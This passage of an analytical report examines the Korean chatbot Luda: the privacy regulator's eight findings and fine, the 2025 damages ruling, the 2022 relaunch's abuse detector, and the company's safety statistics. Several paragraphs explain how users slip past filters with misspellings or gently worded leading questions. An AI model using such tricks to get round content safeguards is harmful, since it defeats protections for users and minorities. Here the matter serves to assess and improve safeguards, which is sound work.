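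The outcome of the petition is unclear. The commission could investigate and make recommendations, but the reports on the petition date from its submission and mention no decision. The privacy complaint led to a fine in April 2021 and a lawsuit by about 400 people.

### Ethics standards before and after Luda

The government had published its first ethical standards for AI in December 2020, the month Scatter Lab launched Luda. The standards predated the scandal but did not prevent it. Lee of The Korea Times concluded that such norms cannot work unless private companies participate.

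JoongAng Ilbo commissioned a 2021 survey of 717 member companies of the Korea Industrial Technology Association, in which 74.1 percent answered that they were not reviewing AI ethics or did not know much about it. The newspaper took this as a sign that a scandal like Luda's could easily happen again.

The figure combines firms that were ignoring the subject with firms whose representative didn't know, so it is less alarming than it looks. Not all members of an industrial technology association are AI developers either, and a paint manufacturer that doesn't use AI has little to review. The share among companies that were building chatbots would be more informative. Without a comparable survey from before the scandal, the result also can't show whether Luda had made firms more careful.

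Oh calls the controversy a pivotal moment that started a nationwide discussion of AI ethics in South Korea, and Choi and Hong describe it as the first case to make the Korean public aware of the issue. The claim that it started the discussion is more convincing for the general public than for officials, who had evidently discussed the subject earlier, since standards already existed in December 2020.

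The best evidence that the case influenced policy concerns privacy. According to headlines in Choi and Hong's sample, the government was preparing rules on AI and personal data, due in March 2021, to prevent "a second Luda". In May the science ministry announced a broader strategy for trustworthy AI. When the ministry held its third AI Ethics Policy Forum for companies and officials in August 2022, Cha, in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'... AI Companies and Government Gather to Discuss*, presented it as dealing with what Luda had left unfinished. The headline is evidence that Luda still shaped how journalists described such meetings, but not that it changed the ministry's decisions.

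There is no comparable evidence that the scandal led to the AI Basic Act, the general law on AI in force in 2026. Critics of Luda called for legislation in 2021, but that alone does not show that the act resulted from the scandal. Lawmakers also had many newer reasons to act. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* analyses 56,468 Korean news articles and 68,393 public comments from early 2023 to mid-2024, a period of heightened interest in generative AI.

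Namgung's worry about regulation has also lasted. In a September 2026 editorial, *AI Ethics and the 'Free Lunch'*, Cho (2026) describes companies as highly wary of the government's new AI Ethics Principles, although these are voluntary and have no legal force. He concedes that companies have some reason for concern, because the principles could become the basis for self-assessment checklists and influence later changes to the law.

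## What the privacy regulator and the court found

Of the three complaints about Luda, only the one about personal data led to official findings. The Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab in April 2021, and in June 2025 a court in Seoul ordered the company to compensate people who had sued over their messages.

### From a couple's chat to Luda's database

Science of Love offered to tell users whether somebody liked them. Users exported a conversation from KakaoTalk with the messenger's backup function, uploaded the file and paid about $4.50 for a report. The app based its assessment on factors such as how quickly each person replied and who usually wrote first.

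The file contained both people's messages. The person who wanted the report had logged in to the app, but their partner had not and may never have heard of it. None of the reports on the commission's decision mentions whether these partners gave any consent.

Scatter Lab kept the messages it had received through Science of Love and Text At and used them from February 2020 to January 2021 to develop and run Luda, according to Jo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

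The company's legal basis for this was three words in the apps' privacy policies, "new service development". It treated logging in as agreement to the policy. Four civic groups objected on 13 January 2021, arguing that the law requires separate consent to each item, Choi reported in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. The company maintained that there was "no legal issue" with its consent, Asia Economy reported around the time officials arrived at the company's office to begin their inspection.

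### Ten billion messages or 9.4 billion?

Most of the published figures are consistent once it is clear what each one counts. According to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, Scatter Lab collected about 10 billion KakaoTalk messages and selected 100 million of them for Luda's database. The commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages, from some 600,000 users, to train the model. The 10 billion may be the same figure rounded up, or Scatter Lab may have discarded some messages before training. Neither explanation accounts for the 100 billion reported in The Korea Times, which is another reason to treat it as a translation error.

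News reports also differ on what was counted. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) describes the 9.4 billion as "conversations", and Jo's opening sentence mistakenly gives 600,000 as the number of conversations rather than people. Park's legal case note, *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (2021), uses a Korean term meaning "conversation sentences", which makes much more sense. The 9.4 billion works out to about 15,700 for each of the 600,000 users. A couple could exchange that many short messages in a year at 43 a day, but few couples have had that many separate conversations.

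The response database, from which Luda 1.0 took the sentences it sent, was only about 1 percent as large as the training data.

### The eight violations

The commission decided the case on 28 April 2021, about 100 days after its investigation began. It was the first time South Korea had penalised an AI company for using personal information indiscriminately. Jo does not number the violations, but there are eight if the two findings about children are counted separately.

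| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to destroy the data of members who had left |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to destroy or separately store the data of people inactive for over a year |
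| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to inform users clearly when asking for their consent |
| Luda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Luda | Used KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them |
| GitHub, a site where developers share code | Published pseudonymised messages with details that could identify people |

The penalty was 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine. The commission also ordered the company to correct its practices.

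Scatter Lab had set no age limit for its services. Yonhap reported that 48,000 children under 14 had used Text At, 120,000 had used Science of Love and 39,000 had used Luda, about 5 percent of Luda's 750,000 users. The total is 207,000, although children who used more than one service may be counted more than once. Luda often played along with sexual messages, but the commission's finding about the children concerned only the collection of their data. After the decision, the company said it was working to restrict its services for children under 14.

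The finding on sex lives suggests that some of the Science of Love conversations discussed sex, and very probably some did. But the information about sex lives could also have come from another part of the apps, such as a questionnaire, so the finding doesn't show how many sexual sentences were in Luda's database.

Because the company failed to delete old data, the collection could still have included messages from a woman who had left Science of Love before Luda existed. It is unclear whether any such messages reached Luda's database.

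### Why logging in was not consent

Scatter Lab argued that users had accepted a policy that mentioned new services, and that Luda was one. The commission rejected this argument because no one could have foreseen from that phrase what the company would do. According to Park, the commission particularly considered that Luda could reveal users' conversations to other people.

Someone who uploads a chat to find out whether her boyfriend loves her might expect the company to use it to improve the analysis, or even to build another app that analyses messages. She has little reason to expect a chatbot to send her sentences to strangers. The commission concluded that Scatter Lab had limited people's control over their information and exposed them to harm they could not predict.

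Companies often collect data before they know what they will build with it. Park explains that they can rarely go back to people for consent later, so they write a vague purpose into the original request. Vague wording doesn't solve this problem, because people still don't know what they are agreeing to. Scatter Lab was also in a better position than most to ask again, since Science of Love was still running and the company could have shown users a new request when they logged in.

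The case was not easy for the commission. "Even the experts did not agree", its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said in remarks quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum. He hoped the result would guide other AI companies, and the commission planned a checklist and on-site advice to help them follow the law.

### Names left in the messages

Scatter Lab might have been able to lawfully use the messages without fresh consent. A February 2020 amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act lets companies process pseudonymised data for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. Pseudonymisation means altering personal data so that nobody can identify the person without additional information. The law firm Shin & Kim says in *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), a note for business clients, that the act permits such processing for developing new services.

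The commission found that Scatter Lab had trained the model without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages. According to Shin & Kim, the commission also faulted the company for sharing the messages in the response database without pseudonymising them.

This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim in January that it had removed identifying details. The claim may have referred to a partial clean-up of the response database. Removing digits, for instance, would delete phone numbers but leave a sentence like "Minji from the flower shop in Mangwon is seeing my ex" (an invented example), which would still identify Minji to anyone who knows the shop.

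From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab published messages on GitHub along with AI models. The 1,431 sentences contained 22 first names and 34 place names, as well as people's sex and whether they were friends or lovers. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that the locations excluded districts and neighbourhoods, but Jo and Park both write that they were at that level, so the Forum's English summary is probably wrong. A former classmate might recognise someone at once from a first name and a neighbourhood, though a stranger could do little with those details.

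Park argues that it is very difficult in practice to pseudonymise chat messages completely. A company can delete the name column from a customer table, but in a chat a name can appear anywhere, misspelt or as a nickname. He thinks companies should not be punished for missing something if they acted without intent or gross negligence. That rule would be reasonable for a company that had made a serious effort, but according to the commission's findings, Scatter Lab had made none with the training data. Park is also a partner at Shin & Kim, so the two legal notes are not independent, and the firm advises technology companies.

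### The lawsuit over the messages

On 15 January 2021, Scatter Lab promised to discard Luda's database and model. According to Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, it planned to do this as soon as the official investigations ended, and to delete the original app data only when users asked. Many angry users wanted deletion, but it could also destroy the evidence that people preparing to sue needed in court.

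By the evening of 21 January, 286 people had signed up for a joint lawsuit. Kang reports that they asked a court to preserve the original 10 billion messages and the 100 million in Luda's database. A Korea Herald report excerpted in the AI Incident Database puts the number who sued that month at around 400. People had to apply to join the case, which English-language reports call a class action, so the compensation is only for those who did, not for all 600,000 users.

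The plaintiffs claimed that Scatter Lab had used their KakaoTalk conversations without their consent to develop and commercialise Luda. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for them on 12 June 2025 and awarded damages of up to 400,000 won per person. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*, a summary of the judgment by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the company had failed to obtain clear, meaningful consent.

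Scatter Lab argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, and that training the model was "scientific research", which needs no consent. The court rejected both defences. The commission's findings about names and addresses had weakened the first. The second depended partly on the first, because the research exemption applies to pseudonymised data, and a company that has left the names in cannot rely on it even if its purpose is scientific.

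It is harder to say whether building a commercial chatbot can ever count as scientific research. Eight months before Luda's launch, the campaign group Open Net Korea argued in *Current Adoption of Pseudonymized Data Does Not Meet GDPR Standard* (2020) that only a public purpose can replace consent, and that researchers who benefit from the new exemption should have to publish and share their results. It would be hard for a private company's chatbot to meet that standard. But the group was complaining that the amendment lacked these protections, so a court could not simply have applied them to Scatter Lab.

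This area of law is still unsettled. In 2017, a member of parliament gave an animal rights group official data on dog farms, with all but the first character of each name blanked out. The group worked out the real names and published a map. Courts in 2024 and 2026 held that even the altered data were personal information and awarded each of the 20 owners 100,000 won, according to 안 in *전국 개농장 지도에 항의전화 쏟아졌다…법원 “가명 처리 개농장 국감 자료도 개인정보 유출*. The group has appealed. The courts' reasoning would not help Scatter Lab, because it means data can still be covered by the law when names are partly hidden.

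In the other case, which went better for business, five mobile phone customers wanted their provider to stop pseudonymising their data for research and statistics. A lower court sided with them, but on 18 July 2025, five weeks after the Scatter Lab judgment, the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back (대법원's *2024다210554 처리정지* (2025)). That dispute was about whether customers can refuse pseudonymisation, while Scatter Lab's main problem was that it had not pseudonymised its data properly.

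Scatter Lab has appealed the judgment, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. No news outlet seems to have reported a ruling on the appeal by early October 2026, so the award is not final.

### What the breach cost

The award was generous by Korean standards. In large data leaks, courts often grant 100,000 won a person, as they did after leaks at three credit card companies in 2014 and the online retailer Interpark in 2016. Asia Today's *개인정보 유출 사고 위자료 ‘10만원’ 공식화* describes a recent case in which hackers stole data on more than 3 million people from the travel agency Modetour. The appeal court kept the award at 100,000 won, partly because names and phone numbers were not closely connected with people's private lives. Messages between couples are more private, which may explain why some of Scatter Lab's victims got up to four times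 as much.

The total was still modest for the company. If all of the roughly 400 people who reportedly sued had received the maximum, it would have owed 160 million won. Paying the same amount to each of the 600,000 users would have come to 240 billion won. The commission's penalty was about 172 won per user, which was not unusually low, since Modetour paid about 247 won for each person affected.

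The small number of plaintiffs is not surprising. Modetour's victims had to weigh court and lawyer's fees against a likely award of 100,000 won, and their lawyer said that people in this position effectively have to give up. From September 2026, the commission was due to be able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their turnover for repeated or serious leaks. Such fines would deter companies more than a few hundred individual claims would.

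### Could the law have reached the remarks or the abuse?

Neither the eight violations nor the reported judgment includes a finding on Luda's derogatory remarks or on what users did to the chatbot. The commission could hardly have ruled on these, because its powers come from a law whose stated purpose is to protect people's freedom, rights and dignity by regulating the processing of personal information (Article 1, Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011)). Luda could have insulted lesbians without breaking this law if every woman in the database had fully consented to the use of her data. The court was deciding a claim for damages over the same data, so it had no reason to judge the remarks either.

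Other laws would have been difficult to apply. South Korea had no general anti-discrimination act in 2021, only proposals for one. Its criminal law on insults protects identifiable people, and a remark about lesbians or Black people in general does not identify anyone. A 2007 act forbids humiliating disabled people with demeaning language and might have been the best basis for a case about one of the remarks. But a court would first have had to decide whether an automatically selected sentence was the company's own expression, and whom it had humiliated.

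Civic groups had complained to the National Human Rights Commission, which could make recommendations but not impose a fine. The AI Basic Act came into force years too late to apply to Luda 1.0. The four civic groups had this gap in mind on 13 January 2021, when they argued that society could not rely on companies' goodwill and needed "realistic and clear legal norms" to control AI.

The users were even less likely to face punishment. A man reporting illegally parked cars in central Seoul lost his temper and sent an official complaints chatbot 36 sexual messages and 39 abusive ones. A court acquitted him in May 2022, according to *AI가수 욕하면 유죄, 챗봇 욕하면 무죄… ‘인간성’이 판단 가른다* (김, 2026). The judges thought an ordinary person would hardly have realised that human staff were involved as well as the AI. A case against Luda's users would have been even weaker, because they knew they were talking to an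 AI and no human counsellor was reading their messages.

Korean courts have punished abuse of a virtual character when they could find a person behind it. 김 describes how a court ordered someone who had insulted the virtual boy band Plave online to pay 100,000 won to each of its five members. The court reasoned that insulting an avatar can injure the person performing as it. Women had written Luda's sentences, but none of them performed as Luda, and the public could not connect the character with any of them. In July 2025, another court acquitted a man who had posted a sexual image combining a naked woman's body with an unidentifiable face, because the law required a real victim.

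### What the privacy breach has to do with the insults

The commission inspected Scatter Lab and confirmed that Luda had replied with stored KakaoTalk sentences, which helps explain the chatbot's remarks. Previously, the only evidence for this account was the company's own statements.

Better privacy practice would not have prevented the insults, however. Pseudonymisation removes names and addresses but not sentences such as "I really hate them". Proper consent would have made the database smaller, but it would still have contained ordinary complaints that could become insults when used to answer a user's question.

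The size of the collection contributed to both problems. Reading 100 million sentences at one a second, without sleeping, would take more than three years. Scatter Lab therefore had to rely on automatic filters, which missed some personal details and some offensive language.

The breach also makes the remarks worse for the women who wrote the sentences, because Luda could reuse a woman's complaint about a meal as a remark against lesbians without the woman's knowledge or consent.

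The database the plaintiffs wanted to preserve was also the best evidence of how the chatbot's remarks arose, but the privacy case did not require anyone to search it for those remarks.

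## The 2022 relaunch and the company's account of its safeguards

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in stages. By 8 June 2022 it was running a pilot of Luda 2.0 and had presented the main improvements at a government forum, according to Cha, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*. By 26 August an open beta test had begun. In October the company spent three weeks comparing the new version with the previous one, and on 27 October it launched the full product, a year and nine months after the suspension. These last dates come from Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, whose English translation mistakenly calls the new app "Naughty" instead of Nutty.

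Running its own messenger gave the company the direct control over user accounts that it needed to penalise abusive users. JoongAng Ilbo reports that by November 2022 the app had a million downloads and 850,000 monthly users. Of these users, 89 percent were teenagers or in their twenties, with about as many men as women.

Nearly all public information about Luda 2.0 comes from Scatter Lab's announcements or from its staff speaking to journalists. The most detailed account is JoongAng Ilbo's report of a visit on 6 December 2022, when its reporter also tried out the training work.

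### Old data, new consent

Several newspapers probably oversimplify when they write that Scatter Lab threw away all of Luda's old data and started again. The company's promise of January 2021, as Koo reported it, covered the conversations stored in its older apps only if users asked. In August 2021 the company told Chae that it had erased the data collected for Luda, had updated the terms of Science of Love, and was asking users again for permission to use their conversations. It could therefore have erased a woman's messages with the old database and then included them in the new one, this time with her permission.

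That would be fair if she understood the request. The regulator had just ruled that accepting a vague policy at login was not valid consent, so the new wording matters, but neither the company nor the newspapers quoted it. Asking the uploaders again also did nothing for their partners, who, as Oh points out, had no way of knowing that anyone had shared their messages.

Jeong Da-un, a machine-learning researcher at the company, told JoongAng Ilbo that the team deleted from the messages every sentence that contained a resident registration number, phone number, card or account number, address, user ID, password or other sensitive detail. Jeong said the team also replaced a person's sex and age with broader categories.

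Deleting the whole sentence is safer than deleting only the digits, but the software first has to find the sentences that contain sensitive details, and names are harder to find than card numbers. Jeong's examples do not include names, although "other sensitive detail" may cover them.

The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* presents removing sex and age as a way to reduce bias. This step is more convincing as a privacy measure, because the wording of Korean messages often reveals the writer's sex, and a model can learn stereotypes from that wording without any label. For instance, a woman may call her older boyfriend "oppa", while a man uses a different word for an older male friend.

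The company told Chae that three people reviewed the data for discrimination, using guidelines it had based on government rules and research on AI ethics. Three people could not read a collection as large as the old one, so they probably checked only the examples that Scatter Lab used for the later stages of training.

### A model that writes its own sentences

In the same interview, the company said it was training Luda to send only sentences that were not in its database. If the database contained "I'm still doing this", Luda might write "I'm working hard". This protects the original writer's privacy but does little about prejudice, because a reworded sentence can express the same hatred, as when "I really hate them" becomes "I can't stand them".

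The October 2022 version used Luda Gen 1, a generative model that Scatter Lab based on OpenAI's GPT-2. Such a model writes a reply one word at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next word and choosing one.

Luda Gen 1 had 2.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. JoongAng Ilbo reported that it was 17 times the size of the previous language model, which implies that the old one had about 135 million. Luda 1.0 used a version of BERT to find its replies, and the standard BERT model has a similar 110 million. Luda Gen 1 was also larger than the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion, so Scatter Lab probably borrowed GPT-2's design and trained a larger model itself. The company told the newspaper that the newest models needed too much computing power and that good fine-tuning would make up for the difference.

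The factor of 17 does not measure quality, because the new model has to generate a suitable sentence, which is harder than selecting an existing one, as the old model did.

The switch from retrieval to generation may also have come late in the testing. *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*, a 2023 news report, dates it to October 2022, and Lee lists Luda Gen 1 among the updates in the official release. People who tried Luda 2.0 over the summer were therefore probably talking to a different system. If so, their months of testing are weak evidence that the model launched in October was safe.

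Lee reports that the new method "fundamentally blocks" sentences written by humans. The method does stop the chatbot from sending strangers a woman's stored messages. But "fundamentally" is too strong, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially passages that occur often. Scatter Lab would have to compare each reply with the training data to rule this out, and Lee does not mention such a check.

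The switch to a generative model could have increased the risk of hate speech. Luda 1.0 could reply only with sentences from a fixed set, which the company could search. A generative model can produce new insults, and nobody can read all its possible sentences in advance. Leading questions are still a risk, because a model trained on ordinary conversation also tends to produce replies that accept their premise.

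Unlike its predecessor, Luda 2.0 could keep a story going while the user typed only the Korean equivalent of "yep", ask a user two hours after they mentioned eating whether the meal was over, and comment on photographs. When someone sent a picture of a ginger latte, it asked whether people eat the herb on top. By December 2022, users were sending about 10,000 photos a day. JoongAng Ilbo describes checks on what users and Luda write, but none on the photos, although an abusive user could send an obscene picture as easily as an obscene message.

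### How the checks work

The safeguards operate in this order, as far as JoongAng Ilbo's description allows a reconstruction:

1. A detector examines the user's message for sexual, aggressive or biased content.
2. If it finds any, Luda sends a reply that staff have written in advance.
3. If the user carries on, the system issues a warning and then restricts the user's access.
4. If the message passes, Luda Gen 1 composes a reply, and the system applies the same criteria to it, presumably before Luda sends it.

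Lee Ju-hong, another machine-learning researcher at Scatter Lab, said the team had studied academic papers and the work of foreign companies such as Meta. Much of it did not fit Korean society or the realities of running a service, so the team wrote its own definition and categories of abuse.

Ko Yu-mi, a data planner at the company, described two kinds of prepared reply. Evasive replies change the subject, and corrective ones tell users that they shouldn't say such things. In JoongAng Ilbo's examples, Luda tells one user to stop swearing, asks another whether he is a pervert and says it is disappointed, and remarks that gender supposedly doesn't matter in love. Staff revised the replies based on how users reacted.

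Suppose a user tells Luda, "Men who cry at films are pathetic." The detector flags this as biased, and Luda replies, "Isn't that a prejudice?", a prepared response quoted by The Asia Business Daily. If the user persists, Luda suggests talking about something else. If he still continues, he receives a warning and may then temporarily lose access. The newspapers do not report how many offences lead to a restriction or how long it lasts.

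Now suppose he puts it more gently: "My brother cried at a film yesterday. Kind of pathetic, right?" The detector may well let this through, since it is a question about one man. Luda Gen 1 then answers "Haha, totally". Nothing in that answer is sexual, aggressive or biased, so a detector that checks it alone will approve it. To catch the problem, the detector has to check the answer together with the question.

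Many of Luda 1.0's notorious remarks probably arose this way, and the company had acknowledged the problem in 2021. The most important fact about the new system is therefore whether its detector took context into account, which none of the newspaper accounts covers.

Detectors can also flag messages that are not abusive. A teenager who tells Luda that a man touched her on the bus has to use words that also appear in sexually abusive messages. If the detector flags her message, Luda may ask whether she is a pervert. Scatter Lab can make the detector less sensitive to avoid such cases, but the detector will then miss more real abuse. Scatter Lab gives no figures for either kind of error in these accounts.

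Song and colleagues note that people get past automatic filters by deliberately misspelling words. A trained detector should catch these misspellings better than Luda 1.0's list of banned words, provided its training examples include them. The penalties also help, because someone who needs 50 attempts to find a spelling that works may lose access first.

With fixed replies, staff know exactly what Luda will send once the detector has recognised a topic. However, a user who enjoys provoking Luda can learn what triggers each reply. Lima and Morisseau's warning that corrections can invite defiance also applies here, though Luda's corrections are short and sound more like an annoyed friend than a lecture.

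### Scoring replies from 0 to 3

The detector can stop bad replies but doesn't make Luda pleasant to talk to, so Scatter Lab also used what it called Relationship Point Fine-Tuning. For example, if a user complains of not having had time to eat, Luda could sensibly reply that people should eat while they work, or it could demand to see the boss because people need to eat. The company wanted replies like the second, which takes the user's side.

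Labellers read an example based on a real conversation between a user and Luda, followed by ten possible replies. They score an unsuitable reply 0, a good one 1, a better one 2 and the best 3. In one example, a user asks Luda to go to the cinema at the weekend. The possible replies include asking what to watch, admitting to not knowing what is on, mentioning an exam on Sunday and expressing a dislike of films.

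The reporter had to consider whether a reply was abusive, suited the season and the time of day, was in character and would keep the conversation going. Some options were traps, such as a reply about the winter holidays in a conversation from July. The reporter finished 13 examples in half an hour. At that speed, 10,000 examples would take one person about 385 hours, although trained staff are presumably faster. Scatter Lab tested employees before letting them do this work.

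This method lets employees and, on this occasion, a journalist read text based on users' chats. After the earlier scandal over private messages, users had good reason to want to know that. JoongAng Ilbo does not report what Scatter Lab had told users about it.

Lee Ju-hong said the labellers' mood strongly affected Luda's behaviour. Just after the scandal, the team was dispirited and scored replies cautiously, which made Luda passive and less fun. The team then deliberately favoured bolder replies, but Luda became too threatening, so the staff had to look for a point in between.

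The scores help explain this, because labellers give each reply a single number for both safety and enjoyment. A labeller who fears another scandal will give 0 to any teasing remark, and the model learns that a bland answer is always safe. If labellers reward boldness, some of the highest scores will go to replies that are almost rude. A separate safety check can ease this conflict, because labellers can then reward wit and rely on the check to catch replies that go too far. Luda 2.0 had such a check, but the trade-off evidently remained.

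The account is believable because it doesn't flatter the company, but it is one employee's recollection and includes no dates, sample replies or numbers. It doesn't show how threatening Luda became or whether any member of the public used that version.

Lee Ju-hong also said that Luda "really grows the way you teach it" and called both failed versions a child. Kim had used a similar comparison in 2021, which Oh criticises for spreading the developers' responsibility across everyone who talks to the chatbot. In Lee Ju-hong's version, the company's own labellers do the teaching, so the responsibility returns to the company.

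### Do people treat a better-liked chatbot better?

Ko told JoongAng Ilbo that abuse fell as the team strengthened the relationship training. She argued that people are not rude to someone they like and care about, and that users were coming to see Luda that way. She added that users now apologised to Luda more readily and picked fewer fights.

Cho and colleagues' study of the Lee Luda Gallery gives some support for this, since people who treated Luda 1.0 as a companion were mostly polite to it. But polite people may be more likely to see a chatbot as a companion. Liking a character also does not rule out sexually abusing it, and some of the users who set out to tame Luda 1.0 were very fond of it.

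Several other things had also changed. Luda 2.0 warned abusive users and restricted their access, which would reduce abuse even if nobody liked the chatbot any better. People had to install a separate app to use it, which may have put off those looking for a quick joke. The publicity that had drawn trolls in January 2021 had also died down.

Scatter Lab had a good opportunity to distinguish between these explanations in its test of 4 to 23 October, which compared the new version with the previous model. If it assigned users to the two versions at random and applied the same penalties to both, a lower rate of abuse in the new group would be evidence for Ko's claim.

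Most of the results Lee reports measure how much people used the chatbot. Weekly conversation per user rose by about 40 percent, and the share of users with more than 300 conversations on their first day rose by 67 percent. Users sent over 63 percent more photos and took about 85 percent more screenshots. The company evidently counted the screenshots as a success, although the first scandal had also spread through screenshots. Lee does not compare how often users abused the two versions.

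### What the 99.56 percent measured

In the October test, 99.56 percent of a random sample of Luda's replies were safe, above the target of 99 percent.

Random sampling is the right method, but a rate of 0.44 percent still means about one unsafe reply in 227. A user who had 300 exchanges with Luda on the first day would receive one or two on average.

Lee's report also omits the sample size. If staff read 10,000 replies and found 44 unsafe, the true rate of unsafe replies is very likely between 0.3 and 0.6 percent, and Luda met the target comfortably. But one unsafe reply in 227 also gives 99.56 percent, and the true rate could then be above 2 percent.

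An average over all replies can hide a serious problem, because most conversations are about things like dinner or exams. If one message in 100 concerned a minority and Luda answered 40 percent of those offensively, 99.6 percent of its replies would still be safe, assuming all the others were harmless. To find out whether Scatter Lab had fixed the failure that made Luda notorious, testers would need to ask Luda about lesbians, disabled people and Black people many times, in friendly and hostile ways, and publish the results for each group.

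### What the 1.61 percent counted

Abuse made up 1.61 percent of all conversation with Luda 2.0 up to the day of JoongAng Ilbo's visit. The newspaper gives this figure right after Ko's remarks about users, so it probably refers to users' messages, not Luda's.

The number came from the company, and almost certainly from its own detector, since nobody could have read so many chats. It therefore depends on Scatter Lab's own definition of abuse and on the detector's mistakes:

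measured rate = (true rate × share of abuse the detector catches) + (share of harmless messages × share of those it wrongly flags)

Suppose 3 percent of messages are abusive, and the detector catches half of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 1.6 percent of all messages. It will flag about the same share if only 0.7 percent of messages are abusive, but it catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These error rates are invented, but without the real ones, the true share of abusive messages could be twice as high as 1.61 percent or less than half of it.

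It is just as important to know whether the company counted messages or chats. If there are 1,000 chats of 60 messages each, and 100 of those chats contain ten abusive messages apiece, then 1.7 percent of the messages are abusive, but 10 percent of the chats contain abuse. A company that wants to look good will prefer the first figure, though that figure may also be easier to calculate.

Scatter Lab says on its recruitment page that Luda has had over one billion conversations with about 2 million users. That is roughly 500 per user, so the company seems to count each exchange or message as a conversation. If it counted the same way in December 2022, then 1.61 percent is a share of messages, and the share of users who abused Luda at least once could be many times higher.

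No comparable figure exists for Luda 1.0. The closest is from Cho and colleagues, who classed 13.93 percent of posted conversations as sexual. However, they counted whole conversations that users had chosen to show off, and human readers did the labelling. Comparing 13.93 with 1.61 would suggest an improvement of almost 90 percent that nobody has measured. The 1.61 figure also cannot be compared directly with the rates for SimSimi, because Scatter Lab used its own definition of abuse.

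The company could have made a fair comparison by running its new detector on its January 2021 logs, unless it had erased them along with Luda's databases. The 1.61 percent figure could still have served as a baseline for Luda 2.0 if the company had published the same measurement every month.

### The ethics checklist

Scatter Lab published a first set of ethical guidelines in early 2022 and replaced it in August with the AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist. It wrote the checklist with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body, and academics, lawyers and civic organisations, according to Oh. Kim Jong-yoon presented the final draft on 26 August at the science ministry's ethics forum. The ministry planned to turn this and similar drafts from other firms into model checklists that any company could use, Cha reported.

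The checklist follows the ten requirements of the national ethical standards for AI, including privacy, respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. It also discusses where Luda 1.0 failed and what the company planned for Luda 2.0. It opens with messages from users who missed Luda. Luda's Facebook page received over 30,000 likes and 10,000 comments on the chatbot's "birthday" in June 2021, five months after the shutdown.

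Oh, who translated the text for a close reading, sees a contradiction between this introduction, which presents Luda as a precious friend, and the rest of the checklist, which treats its problems as technical. The two are not strictly incompatible, since a company can take its users' feelings seriously and still fix its product through engineering. But Oh's observation does expose a gap in the safeguards. Luda's detector screened for sexual, aggressive and biased language, categories that don't cover a lonely user coming to depend on the chatbot. One fan quoted in the checklist had become close to Luda and lost it on the fourth day.

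Oh mainly criticizes the single sentence on sexual harassment, in which the company claims to have considered the matter seriously and to be "continuously thinking about how to grow together while having a positive influence on society". Nobody could check whether a company complies with that. A usable item would be, for example, whether the developers had measured how often users harass the chatbot and what it replies.

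According to Oh, the checklist also fails to address how users behave towards the chatbot. This is a fair criticism of the document, but the product does deal directly with users' behaviour, through the abuse detector and the penalties. Lee reports that Scatter Lab introduced both on the basis of the checklist. Oh acknowledges that the study does not fully address the later versions of Luda.

The criticism of the persona is harder to answer because Luda remained a female university student. When Chae raised the matter in 2021, the company pointed to the women among its developers and denied that it had created Luda for sexual harassment. That response addressed the company's motives, but Oh's objection does not depend on them.

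Scatter Lab added a male character, Kang Daon, a caring 25-year-old art student. Comparing the abuse that he and Luda received would have tested Kim's claim that gender makes no difference, though imperfectly, because Kang Daon was also older and gentler than Luda. The newspaper reports on the two characters contain no figures for this abuse.

The checklist was voluntary, and Scatter Lab judged its own compliance. In September 2023 the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, published chatbot guidelines that are also voluntary, and member companies apply them and judge their own compliance. KISO (2023) describes them as the first guidelines from a private organisation specifically for chatbots. Scatter Lab sat on KISO's technology committee alongside Naver, Kakao and the maker of SimSimi.

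### After the relaunch

Luda 2.0 did not cause a second scandal on the scale of the first, and it helped Scatter Lab's business recover. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, invested in the company in 2023 and planned to build a chatbot service with it. By that November, Luda and Kang Daon together had about 2 million users, and people spent an average of 16 minutes a day talking to Luda, according to The Asia Business Daily.

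The lack of another scandal is modest evidence that the safeguards worked. Journalists and forum users knew what to look for, and a new screenshot of Luda insulting a minority would have been easy to report on. But a chatbot on its own app attracts less attention than one on Facebook Messenger, and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the press had other chatbots to write about.

In September 2023 Scatter Lab launched PingPong Studio, a service that helps other companies build a chatbot with its own persona in two to three months. The service includes technology to stop the chatbot from using abusive language or hate speech. SK Telecom was the first customer and used it for a group of characters. In spring 2024 Scatter Lab launched Zeta, where users chat with many different characters.

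## Outside tests: a dataset built from Luda conversations and a 2026 check of Zeta

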